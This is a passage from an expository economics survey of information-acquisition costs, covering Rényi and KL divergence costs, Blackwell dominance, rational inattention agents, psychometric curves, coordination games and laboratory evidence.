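The Rényi divergence is additive because the probabilities of two independent signals multiply. The sum inside the logarithm for two experiments is therefore the product of their separate sums, and the logarithm turns the product back into a sum. One can also write the divergence with the log-likelihood ratio $\ell$ that appears in the proof of the KL formula:

$$R_t(\mu_1\|\mu_2)=\frac{1}{t-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_1\big[e^{(t-1)\ell}\big],$$

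where the expectation is over signals in state 1. Orders above 1 give extra weight to signals that strongly favour state 1, and orders below 1 reduce their weight. As $t$ goes to infinity, only the single most favourable signal matters.

The table gives the divergences of the 80% test when the agent runs it once, twice, or once with probability one-half.

| Order | Once | Twice | Half of the time | Half of the time, as a share of once |
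|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.446 | 0.893 | 0.211 | 47% |
| 1 (KL) | 0.832 | 1.664 | 0.416 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.179 | 2.357 | 0.754 | 64% |
| ∞ | 1.386 | 2.773 | 1.386 | 100% |

The cost in every row doubles with a second run, so we cannot determine the right order from repetition alone, but we can from dilution. At orders above 1, the diluted test costs more than half as much as the full one, and at infinite order it costs just as much. Bordoli and Iijima note that researchers use the infinite-order measure to study consumer privacy, where the concern is the most revealing thing a data release could disclose about a person, however rarely that happens.

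### Ranking experiments by repeating them

For two states, every additive cost formula combines Rényi divergences. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) derive this theorem in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* from a statistical question that David Blackwell raised in 1951. He asked whether many runs of one experiment can be more informative than the same number of runs of another when the Blackwell order does not rank single runs of the two.

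Two tests that the Blackwell order does not rank can become ranked when each is run twice. An example is the 80% test and an unreliable test that gives a blank half of the time and is otherwise right 99% of the time. Starting from even odds, someone who has to guess the state is right 80% of the time with the first test and 74.5% of the time with the second, but only the second can make her 99% sure, so neither test dominates. Two runs of the 80% test leave her belief at 0.5 with probability 0.32, and otherwise at 0.941 or 0.059. Two runs of the unreliable test leave it at 0.5 with probability 0.255, and otherwise at 0.99 or more, or at 0.01 or less. The second set of beliefs is more spread out in Blackwell's sense, so two runs of the unreliable test are at least as good for every purpose as two runs of the 80% test.

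This restricts additive costs. A cost is Blackwell monotone if an experiment never costs less than one below it in the Blackwell order. If the cost is also additive, two unreliable tests cost $2C(\text{unreliable})$ and two 80% tests cost $2C(80\%)$. Monotonicity requires the first total to be at least as large as the second, so a single unreliable test must cost at least as much as a single 80% test, which the Blackwell order alone does not imply.

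Mu and colleagues define one experiment as dominating another in large samples if $n$ runs of the first rank above $n$ runs of the second in the Blackwell order for every sufficiently large $n$. Their main theorem is that, for two states and bounded experiments, the first dominates the second in large samples exactly when its Rényi divergence is higher at every order, both from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 1. The theorem requires the two experiments to have different highest likelihood ratios and different lowest ones, a condition that fails only by coincidence.

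One half of the proof uses, for every order, a decision problem whose expected payoff rises exactly when the Rényi divergence of that order rises. At order 2, the problem is worth $2p^2/(1-p)$ to an agent with belief $p$ in state 1. With the 80% test this averages $\tfrac12(6.4+0.1)=3.25$, whose logarithm is the 1.179 in the table. An experiment that ranks higher in the Blackwell order earns at least as much in every problem, so all its Rényi divergences are at least as high. Repeating an experiment $n$ times multiplies all its divergences by $n$. So if $n$ runs of one experiment rank higher than $n$ runs of another, the divergences of a single run of the first are also at least as high as those of a single run of the second.

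The other half is harder and needs a new way of stating the Blackwell order. Mu and colleagues adjust an experiment's log-likelihood ratio $\ell$ in state 1 by subtracting an independent exponential random variable with mean 1. They prove that one experiment ranks above another exactly when its adjusted ratio is more likely to exceed every threshold. After $n$ runs, $\ell$ is the sum of $n$ independent terms. Large deviations theory gives the rate at which the probability of an unusually high or low sum shrinks as $n$ grows. That rate depends on the averages $\mathbb{E}_1[e^{(t-1)\ell}]$, which are the Rényi divergences in another form. If one experiment has higher divergences at every order, its adjusted ratio is more likely to exceed every threshold once $n$ is large enough.

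The theorem on costs then takes three steps.

1. Suppose that one experiment has higher Rényi divergences than another. For some $n$, $n$ runs of the first rank above $n$ runs of the second, so by additivity and monotonicity the first costs at least as much, as in the example.
2. The cost therefore depends only on the experiment's Rényi divergences, and it never falls when they all rise.
3. When the agent runs two independent experiments, their divergences add up and so do their costs. A function with both properties extends to a positive linear one, which is a weighted sum or an integral.

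So if a cost for two states is additive, Blackwell monotone and finite for bounded experiments, then there are two sets of non-negative weights $m_{12}$ and $m_{21}$ on the orders from ½ to infinity such that, for every bounded experiment,

$$C(\mu)=\int R_t(\mu_1\|\mu_2)\,dm_{12}(t)+\int R_t(\mu_2\|\mu_1)\,dm_{21}(t).$$

Orders below ½ are unnecessary, because $R_t(\mu_1\|\mu_2)$ is a multiple of $R_{1-t}(\mu_2\|\mu_1)$. This theorem assumes none of the functional form in advance, whereas Rényi's own characterisation and later ones assumed part of it.

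Mu and colleagues use "constant marginal costs" to mean additivity alone. Pomatto and colleagues use the same name for additivity plus linear dilution, which together leave only Rényi divergences of order 1. Whether constant marginal costs imply a particular formula therefore depends on the definition, because additivity alone leaves two schedules of weights undetermined.

The theorem still limits additive prices. The ratio of the unreliable test's Rényi divergence to that of the 80% test depends on the order. It is lowest at order ½, where it is 2.29. It is 2.71 at order 1 and never rises above 3.33. Any weighted sum of the divergences must give a ratio between the lowest and highest of these, so a laboratory with additive, Blackwell-monotone prices that charges 10 for the 80% test must charge between 22.9 and 33.3 for the unreliable one. Mu and colleagues call the lowest ratio, 2.29, the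 dominance ratio. In large samples, each run of the unreliable test can replace at least 2.29 runs of the 80% test, whatever decision the agent faces.

Two tests that the Blackwell order does not rank can become ranked when the agent also has the result of a third, independent test. Mu and colleagues also prove that, apart from the same coincidences, such a third test exists exactly when one of the original two has higher Rényi divergences at every order.

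### More than two states

With more states, the basic additive measures compare all the signal distributions at once. Give each state a weight $w_i\ge0$, with weights that add up to 1 and the largest, $w_{\max}$, below 1, and define

$$D_w(\mu)=-\frac{1}{1-w_{\max}}\ln\sum_s\prod_i\mu_i(s)^{w_i}.$$

With two states and weights $t$ and $1-t$, this is the Rényi divergence of order $t$ when $t$ is at least ½. As one state's weight approaches 1, it becomes a weighted sum of KL divergences from that state to the others. The complete list of additive measures also includes products with exponents outside the range 0 to 1, which correspond to orders above 1.

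Balsubramani interprets these measures in terms of how rarely samples from different states coincide. Suppose one laboratory runs the 80% test $m$ times on a patient in state 1 and another runs it $m$ times on a patient in state 2. The probability that both report the same number of $x$ results is 0.2% for $m=10$. When $m$ is large, one more run in each laboratory multiplies this probability by about 0.64, and $-\ln0.64=0.446$ is the order-½ divergence of the test. Experiments that separate the states better make such coincidences rarer. The weights $w_i$ correspond to the relative sample sizes in the different states.

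A measure of three distributions can behave differently from any combination of pairwise measures. Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, and a test names at random one of the two conditions the patient does not have. Every result is impossible in one of the three states. With equal weights on the states, the product in the formula is therefore zero for each result, and the cost is infinite. But any two conditions share one possible result, so the order-½ divergence for each pair is $-2\ln\frac12=1.386$, and the sum of the pairwise costs is finite. Bordoli and Iijima exclude measures that involve more than two states by using a stronger axiom, which requires one experiment to cost at least as much as another whenever it is at least as informative about each pair of states taken separately.

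The main obstacle was extending the large-sample theorem to more than two states. Mu and colleagues found necessary conditions and conjectured that they were also sufficient, but Balsubramani shows that they are not sufficient for three states. A correct version needs the additional measures on the complete list, including limits of the products above. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues proved such a version in 2024.

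### Convex costs

Bordoli and Iijima replace additivity with a weaker requirement, in the spirit of ordinary production theory. A factory often finds it cheaper to make 1,000 units of each of two goods than 2,000 of either one, and they apply the same idea to information. They impose four axioms:

1. An experiment higher in the Blackwell order never costs less.
2. The cost is mixture convex, so tossing a coin to choose between two experiments costs at most the average of their costs.
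3. The cost is sub-additive, so two independent experiments cost at most the sum of their costs.
4. Running the same experiment $k$ times costs exactly $k$ times as much as running it once.

The third and fourth axioms together imply that if two experiments cost the same, running one of each costs no more than running either of them twice. The fourth axiom excludes the Shannon cost, which is sub-additive but makes the second run of a test cost less than the first. The third excludes the Tsallis costs whenever $\sigma$ is above 1, however close $\sigma$ is to the Shannon case of $\sigma = 1$, because some pairs of tests then cost more together than separately for an agent who starts out nearly certain. KL costs are the only posterior-separable costs that satisfy all four axioms.

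A cost satisfies the axioms exactly when it has the Max-Rényi form

$$C(\mu)=\max_{m\in M}\int D_w(\mu)\,dm(w),$$

where each $m$ in the set $M$ is a list of non-negative weights on the measures $D_w$, including their KL limits. Each experiment is priced at the weighting that makes it most expensive.

The maximum comes from sub-additivity. An additive function of the divergences extends to a linear one, as in the theorem for two states, whereas a sub-additive function that scales in proportion to the divergences is the maximum of a family of linear functions. The cost is fully additive exactly when a single weighting of the divergences gives the maximum for every experiment.

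Mixture convexity eliminates orders above 1. Suppose the agent runs the 80% test ten times with probability one-tenth, and otherwise learns nothing. The second and fourth axioms imply that this costs at most a tenth of ten runs, which is the cost of one run. At order 2, however, one run costs 1.179 and the rare batch of ten costs 9.48. The cost grows without limit as the batches become larger and rarer, so any cost that puts weight on orders above 1 violates the axioms. In the earlier example, where the 80% test costs 10, the permitted price of the unreliable test narrows to between 22.9 and 27.1. These bounds hold for every Max-Rényi cost, additive or not. Linear dilution would fix the price at exactly 27.1.

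Adding the axiom that the cost is linear in dilution gives a simpler case, the Max-KL form, which is the highest of several weighted sums of KL divergences. Pomatto and colleagues had suggested this form as a possible definition of convex costs. One example is the larger of an experiment's two KL divergences, which are 0.368 and 0.511 for the lopsided test. That test and its mirror image, with the two states exchanged, each cost 0.511. Running one of each gives a divergence of $0.368+0.511=0.879$ in both directions and so costs 0.879, whereas running either test twice costs 1.022. The mixed pair costs less because each test has its larger divergence in the direction where the other has its smaller one.

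The Max-KL class includes the additive KL costs and the sampling costs of Li and Liu. None of these sampling costs is additive with three or more states.

The other axiom is independence, which Mensch also used. It requires that mixing two experiments with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. A cost satisfies independence and the four axioms exactly when it is a KL cost or a Rényi cost (a multiple of a single $D_w$). A weighted sum of Rényi divergences of two different orders is additive but violates independence.

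| Cost | Two different experiments together | An experiment run half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Rényi | at most the sum | at most half the full cost |
| Max-KL | at most the sum | half the full cost |
| Rényi, order below 1 | the sum | less than half the full cost, if informative |
| KL | the sum | half the full cost |

### A posterior-separable cost under a convex curve

The order-½ cost shows most easily how a Rényi cost relates to the posterior-separable class. With two states it is

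$$C(\mu)=-2\ln S(\mu),\qquad S(\mu)=\sum_s\sqrt{\mu_1(s)\,\mu_2(s)}.$$

The number $S$ measures how much the two signal distributions overlap. It is 1 for an uninformative experiment and 0 for one that always reveals the state. For the 80% test, $S=2\sqrt{0.16}=0.8$ and the cost is $-2\ln0.8=0.446$. Running the test twice gives an overlap of $0.8^2=0.64$ and costs 0.893. Running it with probability $\frac12$ gives an overlap of $\frac12+\frac12(0.8)=0.9$ and costs 0.211.

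Dilution changes $S$ linearly, and so does any other mixture. The quantity $x=1-S$ is therefore mixture linear, and it is in fact posterior-separable. At even odds its function of beliefs is $G(p)=1-2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0 at the prior and 0.2 at 0.8. For general weights and priors,

$$G(p)=1-\prod_i\Big(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\Big)^{w_i},$$

and the Rényi cost is a fixed function of its expected value: $-\frac{1}{1-w_{\max}}\ln(1-x)$, multiplied by a constant. This function is increasing and convex. Since it is increasing, the Rényi cost ranks experiments exactly as $x$ does, which is why it satisfies independence.

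The curvature is just enough to restore additivity. The first run of the 80% test raises $x$ from 0 to 0.2, and the second raises it only from 0.2 to 0.36, but the curve is steeper there, so each run adds 0.446 to the cost. Bordoli and Iijima show that Rényi costs, together with the KL costs, are the only Max-Rényi costs that are convex, increasing functions of a posterior-separable cost. Denti had proposed such transformations as a practical way to model costs that are convex but not linear in mixtures.

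Without the curve, $x$ is a simple cost with falling marginal costs. Because overlaps multiply, two independent experiments with costs $x_1$ and $x_2$ together cost $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. Bordoli and Iijima trace this posterior-separable cost to a 2023 working paper by Baker, *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in the Cost of Information*. By their account, Baker characterises costs built from such products, with exponents that add to 1 and satisfy a convexity condition. If an exponent exceeds 1, the product averages more than 1, so the cost becomes the average minus 1 to keep it positive, and marginal costs then rise. With exponents 2 and −1, one run of the 80% test costs $3.25-1=2.25$ and two runs cost $3.25^2-1=9.56$, more than four times as much.

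These costs have increasing or decreasing returns. They become additive only after one takes the logarithm, which gives a Rényi divergence between signal distributions rather than an entropy of beliefs.

### Repeating a diluted experiment

The main objection to Rényi costs concerns an agent who can repeat a test until it works. At order ½, the 80% test costs 0.446, and a version that works half of the time costs 0.211. Repeating that version until it works takes two attempts on average, so the expected cost is only 0.421. With a version that works one time in ten, each attempt costs 0.0404 and the expected total is 0.404. This total approaches 0.400 as the chance of success goes to zero.

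That limit is exactly $2x$. For a tiny dilution the convex curve is almost a straight line, so an agent who can repeat failed attempts pays, in effect, the posterior-separable cost that lies under the curve. She saves little on a weak test, but on a strong one she saves most of the bill:

| Order ½ | Cost in one step | Expected total with repeated dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 80% test once | 0.446 | 0.400 |
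| 80% test ten times | 4.463 | 1.785 |
| Learning the state for certain | infinite | 2 |

Repetition therefore removes additivity, the property that motivated the formula. Ten runs of the 80% test now cost about four and a half times as much as one run, and no experiment costs more than 2. Someone who wants an additive cost and believes that agents can see failures and retry at the same cost has to return to linear dilution and the KL formula. If additivity is not required, the Max-KL costs are also unaffected by repetition, because they are linear in dilution. At orders above 1, the agent can instead lower her cost by tossing a coin to decide whether to run the full test. At order 2 this costs 0.589 on average, whereas the diluted test costs 0.754.

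Bordoli and Iijima interpret several of their axioms as ensuring that the agent cannot gain from manoeuvres of this kind. If sub-additivity failed, she would lower her cost by ordering two experiments separately, and if mixture convexity failed, she would lower it by doing the randomisation herself. The costs that Bloedel and Zhong derive from learning in steps are linear in dilution, which rules out Rényi costs of order below 1. Those Rényi costs can describe an agent only where something stops her from trying again, such as a deadline or a blood sample large enough for only one attempt.

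For such an agent the Rényi cost has two advantages over the KL cost. First, it can explain why some laboratory subjects use more actions than there are states, even though it contains no maximum and is a smooth function of the signal probabilities. Second, it can assign a finite cost to conclusive evidence. At order ½, a test that reveals the state half of the time costs 1.386. Under the KL cost, any test that sometimes proves which state is true has infinite cost, even if it usually reveals nothing. This matters for models of research and exploration, in which a breakthrough settles the question but may never come. A test that always reveals the state has infinite cost under both formulas.

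## Which information an agent acquires under each cost

The Shannon, KL and Rényi costs differ in how much they assign to a second run of a test and to certainty. Both differences affect what an agent learns before she acts, even in a simple problem where she guesses which of two equally likely states is true and wins a prize $v$ if she is right.

### How accuracy responds to the prize

Let $m$ be the probability that she guesses correctly. By symmetry it is the same in both states. Let $r=m/(1-m)$ be the odds that her guess is right. She raises her accuracy until its marginal cost equals the prize, which gives one condition for each cost:

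- Shannon cost with multiplier $\kappa$: $\;v=\kappa\ln r$
- KL cost with both coefficients equal to $\beta$: $\;v=2\beta\,(2\ln r+r-1/r)$
- Rényi cost of order ½ with multiplier $\lambda$: $\;v=\lambda\,(r-1/r)$

The KL condition comes from Pomatto and colleagues. The Rényi condition is a special case of a formula in Ui (2026), *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*. The marginal cost of accuracy under the KL cost is a weighted sum of the marginal costs under the other two, so the KL agent's behaviour lies between that of the other two agents.

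Each cost has one free scale. If all three agents are right 80% of the time for a prize of 1, then $\kappa=0.721$, $\beta=0.077$ and $\lambda=0.267$. Their accuracy at larger prizes follows:

| Prize | Shannon | KL | Rényi, order ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.983 | 0.974 |

At a prize of 10, the Shannon agent guesses wrong less than once in a million tries, the KL agent once in 58 and the Rényi agent once in 39.

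The gap arises from the cost of removing errors that are already rare. Suppose an agent errs 1% of the time. Halving that rate would earn her an extra $0.005v$, where $v$ is the prize. This is worthwhile if the prize exceeds 3.5 under the Shannon cost, 23 under the KL cost and 37 under the Rényi cost. If she errs only 0.1% of the time, the prize must exceed 5.2, 215 and 369 respectively to justify halving her error rate.

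To cut a small error rate tenfold, the KL and Rényi agents need a prize $v$ about ten times as large. Each halving of the error rate costs them roughly the same amount, while the gain from halving shrinks with the error rate, so their errors fall roughly as $1/v$. For the Shannon agent, the cost of halving shrinks almost as fast as the gain. Each extra unit of prize multiplies her odds of being correct by four, so her error rate falls exponentially.

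Ui places the Shannon cost and this Rényi cost in one family with a parameter $\alpha$. The Shannon cost has $\alpha=-1$, and with two equally likely states $\alpha=1$ gives half the Rényi divergence of order ½. For $\alpha$ above −1, errors fall in proportion to $v^{-2/(1+\alpha)}$ as the prize $v$ grows, so a higher $\alpha$ makes the agent less responsive to incentives. With $\alpha=3$ they fall as $1/\sqrt v$, so an agent who is right 80% of the time for a prize of 1 is right 90% of the time for a prize of 4. For $\alpha$ below −1, the agent learns the state for certain once the prize is large enough.

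An economist cannot tell these costs apart using money prizes without knowing how much the agent values money. The KL agent's accuracy has the same logistic form as the Shannon agent's, but with a curved function of the prize replacing the prize, so a Shannon agent whose utility of money has that curvature would make the same choices. Pomatto and colleagues suggest paying subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the problem if the subjects maximise expected utility.

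### The logit rule

The Shannon condition is a special case of the formula that Matějka and McKay found for any menu. In terms of the odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ in state $i$, it is

$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid i)}{P(b\mid i)}=\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+\frac{u(a,i)-u(b,i)}{\kappa}.$$

To see why, suppose the agent shifts a little probability from $b$ to $a$ in state $i$. For each unit of probability she gains $u(a,i)-u(b,i)$, and her information cost rises by

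$$\kappa\Big[\ln\frac{P(a\mid i)}{P(a)}-\ln\frac{P(b\mid i)}{P(b)}\Big].$$

At an optimum, the gain equals the extra cost. The overall frequencies $P(a)$ also change, but this has no first-order effect on the cost because they already minimise the expected KL divergence that defines mutual information.

Without the term in $P(a)$, this is the multinomial logit, a common economic model of choice among several options. The agent's prior affects her choices only through this term, as Melo (2026) explains in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*. The term also fixes a well-known weakness of the ordinary logit, where adding an exact copy of an action raises the chance that she takes one of the two. Here, the original and the copy split the original's frequency, and nothing else changes.

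The rule also makes the odds depend on the state only through the payoffs, so merging states with the same payoffs leaves a Shannon agent's choices unchanged. Pomatto and colleagues apply this to a subject who sees 100 dots, some red and some blue, and wins a prize for naming the more common colour. With a uniform prior, how often she answers "blue" is a step function of the number of blue dots. An agent with 80% accuracy answers "blue" 20% of the time on every screen with fewer than 50 blue dots and 80% of the time on every screen with more, whether it has 51 or 99.

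### Response curves under the KL cost

Psychologists call such a plot a psychometric curve, and in perception experiments it usually has a smooth S shape. The KL cost can produce this shape because it has a separate coefficient for each pair of states. Suppose the agent sees one of the four equally likely screens from the discussion of merging states, with 20, 49, 51 or 80 red balls out of 100, and $\beta_{ij}$ is inversely proportional to $(i-j)^2$. Telling 49 from 51 then costs so much that she acquires little information that would distinguish them. If we choose the scale of the coefficients so that she is right 95% of the time on the screens with 20 and 80 red balls, she is right only 51% of the time on the screens with 49 and 51.

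Pomatto and colleagues prove more generally that, in this kind of task, the agent is more accurate the further the count is from an even split, whenever the coefficients fall strictly with the distance between states. With equal coefficients, a KL cost would make her equally accurate on all four screens, as the Shannon cost does, and so would a Rényi cost with equal weights on the states. Bordoli and Iijima also characterise costs built from Rényi divergences between pairs of states, and these costs can put more weight on similar pairs.

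Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, shows why the curve is S-shaped when the state $x$ varies continuously. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of answering "blue". Zhang uses the Fisher information cost of Hébert and Woodford,

$$C=\kappa\int \pi(x)\,\frac{p'(x)^2}{p(x)\,(1-p(x))}\,dx,$$

where $\pi$ is the density of the prior. The cost is high when the answer changes quickly from one state to the next. It is the limit of their neighbourhood-based costs as the states become finer. It is also the limit of Total Information when only neighbouring states have positive coefficients and these are inversely proportional to the squared distance.

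Zhang substitutes $p=(1+\sin z)/2$, which turns the fraction into $z'(x)^2$. With a uniform prior, the optimal $z$ then satisfies

$$z''(x)=-\frac{u(x)\cos z(x)}{4\kappa},$$

where $u(x)$ is the payoff from answering "blue" minus the payoff from answering "red". Zhang compares this equation to the motion of a pendulum under a changing force. Where "red" is the better answer, $u$ is negative and $z$ curves upwards. Where "blue" is better, $z$ curves downwards. Zhang proves that if $u$ is increasing, the response curve itself switches from convex to concave exactly once, unless the agent learns nothing at all. Higher stakes make the curve steeper in the middle and bring it closer to 0 and 1 at the ends.

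Like the KL cost, the nested Shannon entropy of Bloedel and colleagues gives S-shaped curves under simple conditions. It can also make a state with several dimensions harder to learn about than a state with one.

Costs that account for similarity can also change which quantities the agent learns about. Hébert and Woodford consider an agent whose payoff depends on only one of several normally distributed quantities. For example, a farmer's profit may depend on rainfall, which is correlated with temperature. Under the Shannon cost, the farmer's signal is about rainfall alone, but under the Fisher information cost, the farmer chooses the signal that covaries most with rainfall, which also responds to temperature.

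### A bound on how fast choices can change

Pomatto and colleagues also limit how much the agent's choices can differ between two states, without solving for them. Let $d(i,j)$ be a distance between states, and suppose that $\beta_{ij}\ge 1/d(i,j)^2$ for every pair, so that nearby states are expensive to tell apart. If all payoffs lie between 0 and $U$, the optimal choice probabilities satisfy

$$\sum_a\big|P(a\mid i)-P(a\mid j)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{U}\;d(i,j).$$

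The proof compares the most the agent could gain with the least she would have to pay:

1. Information can raise her expected payoff by at most $U$, so the experiment she chooses costs at most $U$. Otherwise she would do better by learning nothing.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the KL divergence between two distributions is at least half the square of the sum of their absolute differences. For the 80% test, that sum is 1.2 and half its square is 0.72, compared with a divergence of 0.832.
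3. The KL cost includes the divergences between $i$ and $j$ in both directions. By Pinsker's inequality and the assumption on the coefficients, these two terms alone cost at least $1/d(i,j)^2$ times the square of the sum.
4. This amount cannot exceed $U$, which gives the bound.

The bound can be very loose. In the example with four screens, it allows the probability of answering "red" to differ by up to 37 percentage points between 49 and 51 red balls, while the actual difference is less than 2. It is useful because it doesn't depend on the number of states or the prior, so the choice probabilities cannot jump however finely the economist divides the range of states. No such bound exists under the Shannon cost, because the jump in choice probabilities stays the same size as the states on either side of it move closer together.

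Pomatto and colleagues treat each KL divergence as an input with price $\beta_{ij}$. If one price rises and the others stay the same, the agent never buys more of that input, just as a firm never buys more of an input when only its price rises. Her choices in states $i$ and $j$ therefore become more alike, or stay equally alike, as measured by that divergence.

### Evidence that confirms and evidence that refutes

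The two coefficients for a pair of states need not be equal, as in the example of the white swans. To see how this affects learning, let $r_1$ be the odds in favour of state 1 when the agent guesses state 1, and $r_2$ the odds in favour of state 2 when she guesses state 2. With equally likely states and a prize $v$, the first-order conditions of Pomatto and colleagues become

$$\frac v2=\beta_{12}\ln(r_1r_2)+\beta_{21}\Big(r_2-\frac1{r_1}\Big),\qquad \frac v2=\beta_{21}\ln(r_1r_2)+\beta_{12}\Big(r_1-\frac1{r_2}\Big).$$

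Suppose the prize is 1, $\beta_{12}$ is 0.18 and $\beta_{21}$ is 0.03. Evidence for state 1 when it is true then costs six times as much as evidence for state 2 when that is true. Her accuracy is 80% when state 1 is true and 70% when state 2 is true. She is 73% sure when she guesses state 1 and 78% sure when she guesses state 2. If the prize rises to 4, these beliefs become 91% and 97%. At both prizes she is surer when she rejects state 1 than when she accepts it, and she guesses state 1 largely because she has found no strong evidence against it. For very large prizes, $r_1$ approaches $v/(2\beta_{12})$ and $r_2$ approaches $v/(2\beta_{21})$, so for a given prize $\beta_{12}$ determines how sure she becomes of state 1 and $\beta_{21}$ determines how sure she becomes of state 2.

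An economist can also recover the coefficients from a single decision problem by solving the two conditions for them. Some choices rule out the KL cost. For example, accuracy of 80% in state 1 and 60% in state 2 would require a negative $\beta_{21}$. Given 80% accuracy in state 1, some KL cost explains the agent's choices only if her accuracy in state 2 is between about 66% and 97%. A Shannon agent with the same even prior and prize would be equally accurate in both states.

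### When an agent pays for conclusive evidence

The agents in the first table never become certain, whatever the prize. Certainty matters more when mistakes are very expensive. Suppose the agent can also decline to guess, for a payoff of 0, while a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one costs her $L$. With the same scales as in the first table, the three agents behave very differently:

| Loss from a wrong guess | Shannon | KL | Rényi, order ½ |
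|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always guesses, almost certain | always guesses, 98.4% sure | guesses 65% of the time, 99.0% sure |
| 100 | always guesses, almost certain | never guesses | guesses 48% of the time, 99.99% sure |
| Unlimited | always guesses, certain | never guesses | guesses 47% of the time, certain |

The Shannon agent can learn the state for certain at a cost of 0.5, so she still learns however large the loss from a wrong guess. The KL agent's cost grows without limit as she approaches certainty. Once the loss from a wrong guess exceeds about 39, no level of accuracy is worth its cost, and she stops learning. Except in a tie, she never combines guessing with declining, because the KL cost is proportional to the probability of running a test. If running a test half of the time is worthwhile, running it every time is worth twice as much.

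Under a Rényi cost, an agent can acquire conclusive evidence as long as her test does not always produce it. When the loss is unlimited, she chooses a test that reveals the state 47% of the time and otherwise provides no information.

Yet when the loss $L$ from a wrong guess is finite, the Rényi agent never chooses fully conclusive evidence. Suppose she starts with a test that never leads to a wrong guess, then allows a tiny error probability $e$. Her expected loss rises by an amount proportional to $e$, but her information cost falls by an amount proportional to $\sqrt e$, which is much larger when $e$ is tiny. She is therefore better off allowing some error. In this example she guesses only when the odds are $L^2$ to 1 in her favour, so a loss of 10 leads her to require odds of 100 to 1.

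Some costs lead an agent to acquire conclusive evidence even when her possible losses are modest. Ui gives an example with three equally likely states. Action $a$ yields 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 but loses 7 in state 3. Action $b$ yields 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2 but loses 8 in state 3. Action $c$ always yields 0.

With $\alpha=3$ and a multiplier of 1, the agent takes $a$ only in state 1 and $b$ only in state 2, each half of the time, and otherwise takes the safe action $c$. She therefore knows the state whenever she takes $a$ or $b$. With $\alpha=1$, which corresponds to a Rényi cost with equal weights on the three states, she takes every action in every state, including $a$ in state 3 about 3% of the time. This is because allowing a tiny probability of error again lowers her information cost by much more than that probability when $\alpha=1$, but only in proportion to it when $\alpha=3$,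 so that a loss of 7 or 8 is enough to outweigh the saving.

### Coordination games

Whether choices jump or change smoothly matters most when each person's payoff depends on what others do. Hébert and Woodford describe a game of speculative attack on a currency peg. Let $x$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, measure the weakness of the peg. The peg breaks if the share of traders who attack is at least $1-x$. Attacking costs $c$ and pays 1 if the peg breaks.

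If every trader knows $x$, the game has many equilibria. When all traders expect the peg to break above some threshold $x^*$, they attack above it and not below it, so the expectation comes true. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that a little private noise in what traders observe can leave only one equilibrium. In Ming Yang's later model, traders choose their information at a Shannon cost, and the game again has many equilibria, even though nobody observes $x$ exactly.

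The logit rule explains why. Let $c=\frac12$, and choose the multiplier so that a trader is 80% sure the peg will break when she attacks and 80% sure it will hold when she does not. Suppose all traders expect a threshold of 0.7. Payoffs jump there, so each trader's probability of attacking also jumps, from 5% just below the threshold to 44% just above it. Breaking the peg at 0.7 takes 30% of traders, so the peg holds below the threshold and breaks above it, as they expected. The same argument works for every threshold between about 0.245 and 0.755.

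This freedom disappears when choices are smooth. If traders face the Fisher information cost, and that cost is low enough that the response curve flattens out before $x$ reaches 0 or 1, Zhang's equation implies that the squared slope of $z$ is $cp/\kappa$ just below the threshold and $(1-c)(1-p)/\kappa$ just above it, where $p$ is the probability of attacking at the threshold. The slope cannot jump, so the two expressions must be equal, which gives $p=1-c$ wherever the traders expect the threshold to be.

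With $c=\frac12$, half of the traders attack at the threshold. If they all expect a threshold of 0.7, where 30% are enough to break the peg, the peg will also break at somewhat lower values of $x$, so their expectation is wrong. The share who attack at the threshold equals the share needed only when $1-c=1-x^*$, so the only possible threshold is $x^*=c$.

In Morris and Yang's analysis, the uniqueness of equilibrium depends on whether the probability of investing can jump at the threshold, not on whether people observe the state perfectly. Hébert and Woodford conclude that their neighbourhood-based costs give a single equilibrium in such games. Pomatto and colleagues draw the same contrast for the KL cost, whose smoothness bound rules out jumps when nearby states are hard to tell apart. An economist who models a currency crisis or a bank run with the Shannon cost may therefore find that its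 timing is arbitrary, whereas with a cost that reflects how similar states are, the timing could be predicted from the fundamentals.

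## What laboratory choices say about these costs

Most of the laboratory evidence on the form of the cost comes from Dean and Neligh (2023). They use the same task as Caplin and Dean, a screen of 100 red and blue balls with payoffs that depend on the number of red balls. Subjects have no time limit, and a few counted the balls. Hurrying gains a subject little because she must stay in the laboratory until everyone has finished, so her mistakes show how much effort she is willing to spend. She faces each decision problem 50 or 75 times.

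The 2017 version of Dean and Neligh describes four experiments:

| What varied | Subjects | Condition tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added option | 28 | Adding an option never makes an old one more popular | Fails |
| Stakes | 52 | No improving attention cycles | Holds for most subjects |
| Stakes | (same) | The Shannon response to incentives | Fails |
| Prior | 54 | No improving action switches | Mostly holds |
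| Prior | (same) | Locally invariant posteriors | Holds only for a small change of prior |
| Similarity of states | 23 (balls), 24 (letters) | Invariance under compression | Fails with balls, roughly holds with letters |

### An added option

One experiment tests whether subjects choose what to learn by adding an option in half of the trials. Each trial has one of two equally likely states, with either 49 or 51 red balls on the screen, and subjects earn points that raise their chance of winning $20. A safe action pays 50 points in both states. A second action pays slightly less on average, for example 40 points in state 1 and 55 in state 2. The added option is a gamble that pays 100 points in state 1 and nothing in state 2.

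If a person's information is fixed, adding the gamble can only draw choices away from the other two actions. If she chooses her information, adding the gamble may lead her to take one of those actions more often. A Shannon agent with a multiplier of 20 points never takes the mild bet when the safe action is her only alternative, because the bet is not worth studying the screen for. Adding the gamble makes studying worthwhile, and the mild bet is her best action when she finds that the state is 2. With all three actions available, she takes it 94% of the time in state 2.

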